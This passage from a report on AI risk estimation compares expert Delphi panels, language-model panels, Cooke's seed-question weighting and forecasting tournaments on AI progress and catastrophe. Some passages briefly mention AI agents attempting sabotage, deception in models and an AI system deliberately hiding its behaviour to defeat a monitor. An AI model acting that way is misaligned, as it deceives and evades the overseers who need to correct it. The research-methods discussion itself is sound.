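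The financial threshold was originally $10 billion. During pilot tests with six experts, the team learned that some risks already cause more damage than that each year, so it raised the threshold to $100 billion. That left a gap in the scale, because "severe" losses stop at $10 billion and a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. The scale also describes losses above $100 billion as "economic collapse", although $100 billion is only about 0.1% of the world's annual output. An expert who thought about the dollar figure could reasonably give a much higher probability than one who thought about "economic collapse".

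The estimates also depend on how experts added up losses. AI-assisted fraud that costs $20 billion a year would reach $100 billion in five years without any single event that most people would call a catastrophe. Experts gave environmental harm a 12% chance of catastrophe with mitigations, which could reflect fears of ecological collapse, an accumulation of costs, or both. That estimate also comes from the smallest group of raters in the study.

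The 10% cutoff is also arbitrary. The interval for false information starts at 8.9%, so another sample of similar experts might have put that risk below the cutoff. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it. The intervals don't account for the effect of such changes, or for any error that most experts share.

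Readers also can't add the probabilities together. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, but it would be only 10% if the same event would trigger all of them. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this combined probability and think the risks are probably correlated. Some risks also overlap by definition. For example, an attack with an AI-designed bioweapon would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

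According to a footnote in the paper, the percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies." The team chose specialists in AI risk because distinguishing among 24 technical risks requires specialist knowledge. These panelists had no record of accurate forecasting, and the paper acknowledges that their probabilities may be less well calibrated than forecasters'.

The publicity omits much of that caution. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's public summary, states in a heading that 18 of the risks "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes", although the next sentence attributes this to experts. Both the summary and the paper add that most or many risk-management frameworks would treat such a probability as intolerable. A news article from MIT Sloan, the university's business school, describes AI's catastrophic risks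 as "far above standard tolerability thresholds".

But those thresholds are limits on the actual probability of a harm. Comparing them with the panel's figures assumes that the panel is roughly calibrated, which is not claimed in the footnote. A policymaker can instead ask how wrong the experts would have to be for the decision to change. If they overestimated every risk tenfold, a risk they put at 10% would really be 1%. A government might still find a 1% chance of a million deaths unacceptable, but accept a 1% chance of $100 billion in losses.

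Comparisons with other forecasts don't show how accurate the panel is. Saeri and colleagues write that their results agree with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that standard would count 2% and 20% as agreeing. They cite a question on the forecasting site Metaculus that has different thresholds, 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Forecasters in the existential-risk tournament gave much lower estimates for 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, but the tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of about 800 million people. Far fewer events would meet that definition, so these forecasters could have agreed completely with the Delphi panel about the chance of a million deaths.

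### Panels that estimate steps in a risk model

A Delphi panel can also estimate the separate steps that lead to a harm, which makes its reasoning easier to check. For example, a simple model of ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, might use:

yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

In an invented example, 100 attackers make 20 attempts each, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes a loss of $500,000, for a total of $50 million. If AI raised attempts to 30 per attacker and the success rate to 8%, the total would be $120 million. Experts who disagree about the total can find out which step they disagree about, and new data can replace a single estimate.

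The weakness is that errors multiply. If an overly worried panel makes each of the four estimates 1.5 times too high, their product will be about five times too high.

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes two studies that used expert panels in this way. In one, Murray and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely attackers would be to develop working malware with a language model's help. They described the model's ability by the hardest of five hacking challenges it could solve, and told the experts to assume a 25% chance of success without AI help. Barrett and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to ten quantities in a ransomware model, including the number of attackers and the size of ransom payments.

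Murray and colleagues' two panels both gave higher probabilities when the AI model could solve harder challenges, but their estimates differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. Whatever the true values are, at least one panel must have been off by 8.3 points or more on average. Dalkey had warned that panels reliably reproduce each other's results only under certain conditions, including random selection from the available experts, and that organisers of small advisory groups probably never select members that way. Running two panels doubles the cost, but it reveals differences between panels that agreement within a single panel would hide.

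### Replacing panelists with language models

Three rounds of a human Delphi study typically take three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz tried replacing every participant with a language model. They gave five copies of a model different roles, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. Each copy made an estimate and explained it, another copy summarised the answers without attributing them, and the panel then revised its estimates.

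Nobody can observe the true probability of many cyberattack steps, so Lorenz and Fritz tested their method on a similar task with known answers. They took three benchmarks that record how often various AI agents complete hacking tasks, hid one agent's result, and asked the panel to predict it from the others. For the two main models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. The predictions correlated with the true results at 0.91 to 0.98.

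They then hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks to see whether the estimates depended on them, and the correlation fell below zero on two of the three benchmarks. Restoring the agents' names brought back most of the lost correlation, so the panels seem to have relied mainly on knowing which AI systems are generally stronger.

This is good evidence that language models can predict benchmark results, but it doesn't test the Delphi process, because the panels made these predictions in a single round. It also doesn't show that the models can predict what criminals will do with AI, which depends on motives, defences and law enforcement as well as technical skill.

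Lorenz and Fritz also compared full panels of models with human experts. On Murray and colleagues' questions, GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by an average of 5 points, less than the two human panels differed from each other. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were about 13 points higher on average. Models and people disagreed most about open-ended counts, such as the number of attackers, and about the distant future. A third comparison covered how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels by 2050 under high warming, and the models' median estimate was about half the human median. Matching human experts is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that a model is accurate, because the experts may be wrong.

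Five copies of a model are also far from equivalent to five independent experts. On Barrett and colleagues' questions, copies with different roles differed by only 2.4 percentage points before they saw feedback and by 0.5 points afterwards. Different models playing the same role still differed by 4.4 points after feedback. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that first-round spread and disagreement between models are better signs of uncertainty than the final spread. One panel's final answers, seen alone, would make the panel look far more certain than it should be.

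The most useful feature of a model panel may be that it can repeat a study cheaply. In the ransomware study, the models' estimates of ransom payments were much lower than the human panel's. Their written reasoning showed that most of the models had multiplied two figures from the briefing, the 30% of victims who pay and the $550,000 those victims pay, to get $165,000 per attack. When Lorenz and Fritz clarified that they wanted the amount paid by those who pay, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. A survey team could use such a panel to find ambiguous questions before sending them to human experts.

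Language models are harder to defend as a source of priorities. *PSI-Delphi* (Khan and Prithula, 2025) proposes using artificial experts to set the weights that policymakers give to different considerations when no objective answer exists. Lorenz and Fritz could hide benchmark results and check whether their panel predicted them, but these weights have no known answer to check against. Where the weights express values, such as how many jobs are worth one life, agreement among copies of a language model gives officials no reason to adopt them.

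## What does testing experts on known answers add?

A Delphi study usually counts every panelist's answer equally, although some panelists may be much better than others at judging what they don't know. Structured expert judgment collects estimates under a fixed protocol that records each expert's uncertainty. Some versions also test the experts on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn, and give more weight to the estimates of experts who do well.

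The best-known version is the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed with colleagues from the late 1980s. Analysts have since used it with more than 100 expert panels, on subjects from volcanoes to food poisoning. One panel for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016 contained salmonella, and the answer was 200 (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020, *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*).

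### From seed questions to weights

Experts answer each question with three values. An expert who answers the salmonella question with 100, 250 and 600 gives a 5% chance that the true number is below 100, a 50% chance that it is below 250, and a 5% chance that it is above 600. These values create four intervals, and the true number, 200, falls in the second. Over many questions, a calibrated expert's intervals should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values.

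Suppose two experts, Nadia and Omar, each answer ten seed questions.

| | Below the 5% value | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% value | Mismatch | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected on average | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Nadia | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| Omar | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10.62 | 0.014 |

Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, give the formula for the mismatch:

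mismatch = 2N × Σ s × ln(s / p)

Here N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true values that fell in an interval, and p is the share expected there. Empty intervals add nothing. For the two experts:

Nadia: 20 × [0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45)] = 2.11

Omar: 20 × [0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05)] = 10.62

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates it from a standard statistical distribution (chi-square with three degrees of freedom), which gives only an approximate probability for ten questions. Omar scores badly because half the true values fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. With ten questions, the best possible score is about 0.83 rather than 1, because a perfect match would require 4.5 true values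 to fall in an interval.

An expert could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the Classical Model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst sets a background range that extends slightly beyond all the panel's answers. The score is Σ p × ln(p / r), where p is the probability assigned to each of the expert's intervals and r is the share of the background range that the interval covers. On a background range of 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. One who answers 40, 50 and 60, a range half as wide, scores 1.15.

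An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their average information score. If Nadia and Omar are equally informative, Nadia gets 39 times as much weight, or about 97.5% of the total. Colson and Cooke (2018) write in *Expert Elicitation* that information scores typically differ by a factor of about three within a panel. Even if Omar's score were three times Nadia's, she would still get 93% of the weight, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by sounding precise.

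Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one whose combined answer scores best on the seed questions.

Finally, the analyst takes a weighted average of the experts' whole probability distributions. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged distribution keeps both ranges as possibilities. Averaging the ends of the ranges would wrongly give 5 to 6, which both experts think very unlikely.

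### Most experts fail

Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Only 87 of the 320 experts they scored, or 27%, had a calibration score above 0.05. If all 320 had been perfectly calibrated, about 16 would have fallen below that level by chance, but 233 did. More than half of the 320 scored below 0.005. When Cooke and colleagues extended the data to 49 studies and 530 experts, about three-quarters still scored below 0.05.

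These people were established specialists. An expert can know a great deal about a subject and still give ranges that are too narrow, so their failure doesn't mean they knew little. But such ranges are a serious problem when a policymaker needs to know how wrong an estimate could be.

Reputation is a poor guide to which experts will do well on questions with known answers. Colson and Cooke describe a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another correlated with years of experience and publications, but not with performance on test questions. Practitioner surveys often choose respondents by publications and job roles, so the people they select may be knowledgeable but not well calibrated.

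Seed questions can also expose an error that a whole panel shares. In a study of how radioactive particles settle on the ground, 13 of the 14 true values were above the median of the equally weighted answers. Weighting the experts by their calibration helped there because at least one of them was well calibrated, but weighting can't help if everyone is wrong. In a study of how radioactive material moves through soil, all four experts did badly, and so did every combination of their answers.

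### How much does weighting help?

Analysts usually compare a combination that weights experts by their test performance with one that gives every expert equal weight. They score each combination as if it were an expert, multiplying its calibration score by its information score.

Testing the weighted combination on the same seed questions that set its weights gives it an unfair advantage. The fairest test would use the questions of interest, but analysts rarely learn the answers to those; they did in only two of the first 45 studies. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested the combination on the other 20%. With ten seed questions, there are 45 ways to choose the eight that set the weights, and they averaged the results over all 45.

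| Studies | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 45 panels up to 2006 | The questions that set the weights | Equal weights scored best in 1 |
| 33 studies, 2006–2015 | The questions that set the weights | Performance weights beat equal weights in 31 |
| The same 33 studies | Held-out seed questions | Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 |
| 49 studies since 2006 | Held-out seed questions | Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 |

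If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win at least 42 of 49 comparisons less than one time in a million. But the advantage shrinks on questions that weren't used to set the weights. In the 33 studies, the weighted combination typically scored only 1.4 times as high as the equal one on those questions, compared with 3.4 times as high on the questions used to set the weights.

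The remaining advantage of performance weights is narrower ranges. On held-out questions in the 49 studies, the performance-weighted combination had an average calibration score of 0.43, slightly worse than the 0.54 for equal weights. In the 33 earlier studies, its information score was about twice that of equal weights, so its ranges were about half as wide. A regulator choosing the height of a flood barrier might prefer the wider ranges, because underestimating the worst case could be disastrous. Performance weights would help more someone whose wide range covers every option under consideration. Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to equal weights if the result is acceptably calibrated.

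Asking for ranges also improves best estimates. In the salmonella example, the average of the experts' middle values was 533, far above the true value of 200, while the medians of the equal-weight and performance-weight distributions were both close to 200. Across 570 questions, the error from averaging middle values was typically 1.46 times the error from combining the distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error from combining them with performance weights. So about three-quarters of the improvement came from asking for ranges and combining them properly, which requires no seed questions. The comparison also overstates the benefit of performance weights, because it tested them on the same questions used to set them.

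### Ten questions are a small test

With ten seed questions, a single answer can change an expert's calibration score fivefold. Suppose eight of the ten true values fall inside an expert's range, four on each side of the median, and two fall above the range. The expert's score is 0.30. If one more value had fallen above the range, the score would have been 0.06, and the expert might have lost most or all of their weight.

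An expert's weight can depend on which seed questions are used. A 2018 study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues set the weights with different groups of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. Seven of those eight received all the weight with some groups of questions and none with others. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method in general, but not any particular set of weights.

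In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested how well performance weights do on questions that weren't used to set them. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, set the weights with the rest, and tested the weighted combination on the missing question. Performance weights won in nine of 14 studies, and at least that many wins would occur by chance about 21% of the time. Two later analyses by other researchers ran similar tests on more studies. One found a significant advantage for performance weights, and the other found none.

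*Response to discussants* (Cooke, 2008) objects that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. They have equal weight, so their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the expert who expects heads, who then gets four times as much weight as the other. The combined forecast for heads rises to 68%, and the analyst tests it on the removed tail. Removing a head causes the opposite error.

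The bias is real, but the example also shows how much the weights can depend on one question. Cooke tested performance weights by dividing the seed questions in half and using each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of 26 comparisons, but all 13 studies had at least 16 seed questions, more than most studies use. Cooke also co-wrote most of the favourable evaluations. The data are public, so others can check them.

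Luck alone can't explain the differences between experts. Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create imaginary experts who differed only by chance. If the real experts had also differed only by chance, the real panel's average calibration score would have been above the shuffled median in about half of the 49 studies, but it was above the median in 42.

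The choice of seed questions may matter more than the choice of experts. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) found that differences between questions accounted for more of the variation in 6,761 forecasts than differences between experts. General-knowledge questions don't work, because performance on them doesn't predict performance in an expert's own field. Questions on the right subject can also fail. A panel on space debris had to estimate how many tracked pieces entered orbit in particular past years. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the numbers had gone up and down almost at random.

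Researchers also disagree about what the test should reward. Cooke describes two forecasters who each give the chance of rain on 1,000 days, using probabilities from 5% to 95% equally often. One is perfectly calibrated. For the other, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when the forecast is above 50%. The second forecaster is badly calibrated but has the better Brier score, 0.08 compared with 0.17. Cooke uses this to show that such scores don't measure calibration. But the second forecaster is more useful, so calibration shouldn't be the only test when the questions are about whether something will happen.

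Performance weighting may also be hard to defend politically. In 13 of the 33 studies, one expert received all the weight. Cooke and Goossens reply that experts with no weight still contribute, because their answers show how robust the result is. That is reasonable statistically, but a minister may not want to base an expensive rule on one person's judgment, especially since published studies usually don't reveal who gave which answers.

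### A policy use: invasive species in the Great Lakes

Colson and Cooke describe a study that estimated the cost of a harm nobody could measure directly. Ocean-going ships that reach the Great Lakes through the St. Lawrence Seaway have brought in invasive species. The savings on transport are easy to calculate, but calculating the damage to fishing and water supplies depends on knowing what the lakes would be like if the ships had never come.

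Nine experts answered 13 seed questions, such as how many pounds of fish commercial boats would land in 2006, and 41 questions of interest. Official reports later supplied the answers to the seed questions. The best expert's calibration score was 0.45, and the worst expert's was about two in a billion. Only two experts received any weight. Combining their answers gave median estimates similar to those from weighting all nine experts equally, but equal weighting gave ranges that were 34% wider on average.

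The study put the median damage at $138 million a year. Over 50 years, preventing further invasions would avoid about $1.45 billion in losses, slightly more than the $1.41 billion the seaway would save in transport costs. Closing the seaway to ocean-going ships would therefore take 49 years to pay off, while milder measures, such as making ships exchange ballast water in the deep ocean, would pay off sooner. Colson and Cooke report no decision that followed from these figures, but the comparison gave officials a reason to consider the milder measures first.

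Cooke and colleagues write that the Classical Model was also a key aid to decisions during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. In 2017, the US National Academies recommended the approach for work on the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the harm from each extra ton of emissions.

### Two alternatives: IDEA and Sheffield

The IDEA protocol is a modified form of Delphi with a group discussion. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) applies it to the separate steps in a model of AI risk:

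1. Investigate: each expert studies the same material, makes a private estimate and writes down the reasons.
2. Discuss: a facilitator leads a conversation about the estimates, concentrating on disagreements.
3. Estimate: each expert makes a second private estimate, with no obligation to agree or to change anything.
4. Aggregate: the analyst combines the second estimates.

To reduce overconfidence, experts using IDEA give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. Thinking about the extremes first makes people less likely to build a narrow range around their best guess.

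The quality of an IDEA exercise depends on how much time experts have. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) draws on a workshop on AI-assisted malware that followed similar steps. For each task, experts had seven and a half minutes to make a first estimate, five for discussion and two and a half to revise their estimates.

The Sheffield framework, developed by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, aims for one distribution that the group accepts. Experts first make private judgments. After they discuss these, a facilitator asks what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. This lets experts agree on an answer without giving up their own views. The group can also give less weight to a weak argument, which a formula based on seed questions can't do. The risk is that a confident speaker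 persuades the group, and Colson and Cooke warn that methods based on group interaction can fail to prevent such problems.

Neither alternative has a public record of accuracy comparable to the Classical Model's. Both can work without seed questions, which makes them less work to run and usable on more topics, but then there is usually no way to check the experts' accuracy. An analyst can add seed questions to either method, and in IDEA the results could then set the weights in the final step.

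### What could AI safety experts be tested on?

Cooke's studies often take seed questions from forthcoming reports, unpublished data and unusual breakdowns of existing data. AI safety should have plenty of these, because companies and government institutes constantly run tests before publishing the results. An analyst could ask practitioners to estimate:

- the share of planted flaws that a team of auditors found in an AI model;
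- the share of an AI agent's sabotage attempts that a monitoring system caught;
- how much a new training method reduced deception in an unpublished experiment;
- how many incidents of a certain kind a public database will record next quarter.

The analyst would have to exclude anyone who had seen the results, which could be hard in a small field where people often work together. The analyst would also need to replace questions often as AI systems improve.

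The Classical Model has worked in at least one related field. In a panel on information security, 13 experts answered ten seed questions. Weighting the experts equally and weighting them by performance both gave good calibration scores (0.80 and 0.71), but performance weights gave a higher information score (1.7 compared with 1.0).

Testing experts on known answers is not yet established practice in AI risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, calls calibration against known outcomes "a key unresolved challenge". Participants also worried that few experts understand both AI development and the areas where it could cause harm.

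*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to panels of language models that answered exam questions in many subjects. With five seed questions per subject, Cooke's weights gave 85.9% correct answers and a simpler system of global weights gave 86.5%. With fifty, Cooke's weights gave 87.4% and global weights gave 86.8%. Lorenz and Fritz's panels took a similar kind of test, predicting hidden benchmark results. Neither result shows how well human practitioners would do, but the exam results suggest that detailed weights need many seed questions. An AI safety survey with only a few seed questions for each specialism might do better to test general calibration.

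### From measurable questions to unprecedented ones

Good performance on seed questions is most informative when the questions of interest are similar to them. A Dutch study of flood defences used water levels about two metres above the baseline as seed questions and asked about levels above three and a half metres. The experts had to extrapolate, but they were still estimating how far water levels would differ from a model's predictions. An AI equivalent might test experts on minor failures of monitoring systems before asking about serious ones. This would work only if serious failures have similar causes. An AI system that deliberately hid its behaviour might defeat a monitor in ways that accidental failures would not reveal.

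Seed questions also can't show whether someone's very small probabilities are right. If an expert correctly gives each of 50 independent disasters a 1% chance, there is a 61% chance that none of them happens. If the true chance of each is 3%, there is still a 22% chance that none happens. The absence of disasters would therefore be only weak evidence that the expert was right, and few analysts could find even 50 suitable events. Forecasting tournaments provide better evidence on whether skill carries over from one kind of question to another.

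Some questions may have no experts in this sense. Cooke and Goossens argue that expert judgment needs a body of relevant theory and measurement, which will also provide material for seed questions. Colson and Cooke add that predictive expertise may not exist when an outcome depends heavily on how people behave. That could apply to whether an AI treaty would hold, or how companies would respond to a liability law. If an analyst can't find relevant seed questions, Cooke and Goossens recommend a more modest aim, such as a "census" of the views in an expert community, which is what most practitioner rankings already are.

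A full Classical Model study takes one to three months of work, and Cooke and colleagues discourage using mailed questionnaires to measure uncertainty. Even so, a survey team could add ten seed questions to an ordinary practitioner survey without using the answers to weight respondents. If 40 of 50 respondents gave ranges that were much too narrow, readers would know to distrust the precision of their other estimates. The team could also publish the ranking from the best-calibrated respondents beside the ranking from all respondents. If the two differed greatly, readers would have reason to look for the cause before acting on either.

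## How have AI experts and forecasters done when their predictions could be checked?

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities for future events, and the organisers later score their accuracy. Tournaments test people on many more questions than the ten or so seed questions in a typical study of structured expert judgment. Several have covered AI, and enough of the outcomes are now known to compare AI experts with superforecasters and with simple statistical rules.

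### Political experts and the first superforecasters

According to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts often disagreed about how the Cold War was going. He spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 political experts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the experts were less accurate than crude statistical rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue.

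*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a paper on an early survey of AI researchers, mentions this record as a reason to doubt AI experts too. It also gives a reason for optimism about their forecasts, which is that longer-term progress in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy has been regular, even though single breakthroughs are unpredictable.

In 2011, a research agency of the US intelligence services began a forecasting tournament on geopolitical questions. Tetlock and colleagues called the most accurate 2% of forecasters in each year superforecasters. These forecasters stayed accurate in later years, so luck can't fully explain their results.

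*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2014) reports that three other measures improved forecasters' accuracy. The first was a short course in probability, given to randomly chosen forecasters, that taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before. The second was putting other forecasters in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons. The third was grouping the best forecasters together.

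The team also improved the way it combined forecasts. If ten people have different evidence and each gives an event a 70% chance, their combined evidence usually justifies a higher figure. One common correction is:

combined probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Here p is the average forecast and a is a number above 1, which the analyst chooses using past questions. With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%. The correction would make the forecast worse if all ten people had relied on the same article.

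In *Asking Better Questions*, Dardaman and Gupta (2023) recommend forecasting to policymakers as a "first line of defense" in adapting to AI, and expect superforecasters' insights to be the most reliable. There is good evidence that crowds can forecast well in general. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, in which forecasts generally matched how often the events happened. But the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, so a good overall record doesn't guarantee good forecasts about AI.

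### Early contests on AI progress

In a quick check by Rethink Priorities, the milestone forecasts that AI researchers made in 2016 had a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The score depended partly on the author's judgment of what had happened. It was 0.19 until the author reconsidered whether AI had met two of the milestones, one of them about the video game StarCraft.

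In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, with prize money for participants. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 questions that had resolved by June 2023. The site's combined forecasts scored 0.70 on average, only a little better than the zero someone would have scored by treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely. The site's average for all questions of this type was 2.17.

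Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. Prieto suggests that AI may improve surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects elsewhere lag behind, but doubts that every other indicator measured AI progress well.

A mix of leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on an earlier set of questions, but that average came from only 11 questions, which may have been easier.

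### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest contest between superforecasters and experts on catastrophic risk ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 169 participants to forecast threats from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change.

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded people for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Participants first made forecasts alone. They next discussed the questions in teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed teams. In the final stage, each team could read another team's arguments.

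Few people changed their minds. The median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9%. For human extinction, the medians were 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, they were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, which is true in percentage points. The ratios were similar, however. The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war (0.55% compared with 0.074%). People who gave high estimates for one risk also tended to give high estimates for the others, so part of the disagreement about AI may have been a more general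 disagreement about how fragile humanity is.

Participants who discussed the tournament online gave practical reasons why the arguments had so little effect. One had spent 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for replies, by which time the details had faded from memory. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects.

The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may not have been typical of their fields.

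### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
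| Its score on MATH, a test of difficult mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures appear to be the average probabilities people gave to a result at least as good as the one that occurred. A well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50%, not 100%, over many such questions, because results would land above and below the middle forecast equally often. By that standard, 9.7% is very low and 24.6% is still low. But there were only four outcomes, and rapid progress in language models probably contributed to all of them, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

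The experts' lead on AI may also come partly from optimism about the technologies they study. Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

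Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst of these groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, by about one standard deviation. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

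The institute explains that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Such questions make a rule that assumes no change look better than it is. Suppose 20 independent events each have a 5% chance of happening. There is a 36% chance that none happens, in which case a forecaster who gave each event 0% scores better than one who correctly gave each 5%. A policymaker who wants warning of rare disasters would still be better off with the second forecaster.

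### Accuracy and views on catastrophe

The institute wanted to know whether people who forecast accurately in the short term would lean towards one side on long-term risk, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero.

Participants with the best accuracy scores were no more likely than those with the worst to favor either the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of AI-caused extinction or the experts' estimate of 3%. A superforecaster could still cite a record of accuracy, and an AI expert could reply that experts underestimated AI progress by less, but participants' accuracy gives policymakers no reason to prefer one estimate to the other. The same applies to practitioner rankings, because predicting benchmark scores well does not show that a respondent is good at comparing catastrophes.

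Skill at forecasting benchmark scores might not carry over to estimating the chance of extinction. Forecasters can predict next year's scores by looking at previous years, but the chance of extinction depends on what much more capable AI systems would do, whether people could stop them and how governments would react, and there are no past cases to learn from.

Still, the result doesn't prove that everyone's judgment about catastrophe is equally good. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance. Scores on 38 questions also reflect a lot of luck. If lasting skill accounted for only a quarter of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15 (0.3 × √0.25) and could easily have gone undetected.

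More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. These answers will provide a better test, but 2030 is still far from the end of the century.

### Passing a test and doing the work

Forecasts about AI and biological weapons have been wrong in both directions. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, and 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

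Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

That error also affects the risk estimate. A person's overall estimate should be an average of the risk with the new capability and the risk without it, weighted by how likely each situation is. Someone who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the capability must therefore think it has at most a 20% chance of arriving in time (0.3 / 1.5), and less if they see any risk without it. Group medians need not follow this formula exactly. But a policymaker who quoted the 0.3% after April 2025 would have been relying partly on a mistaken forecast.

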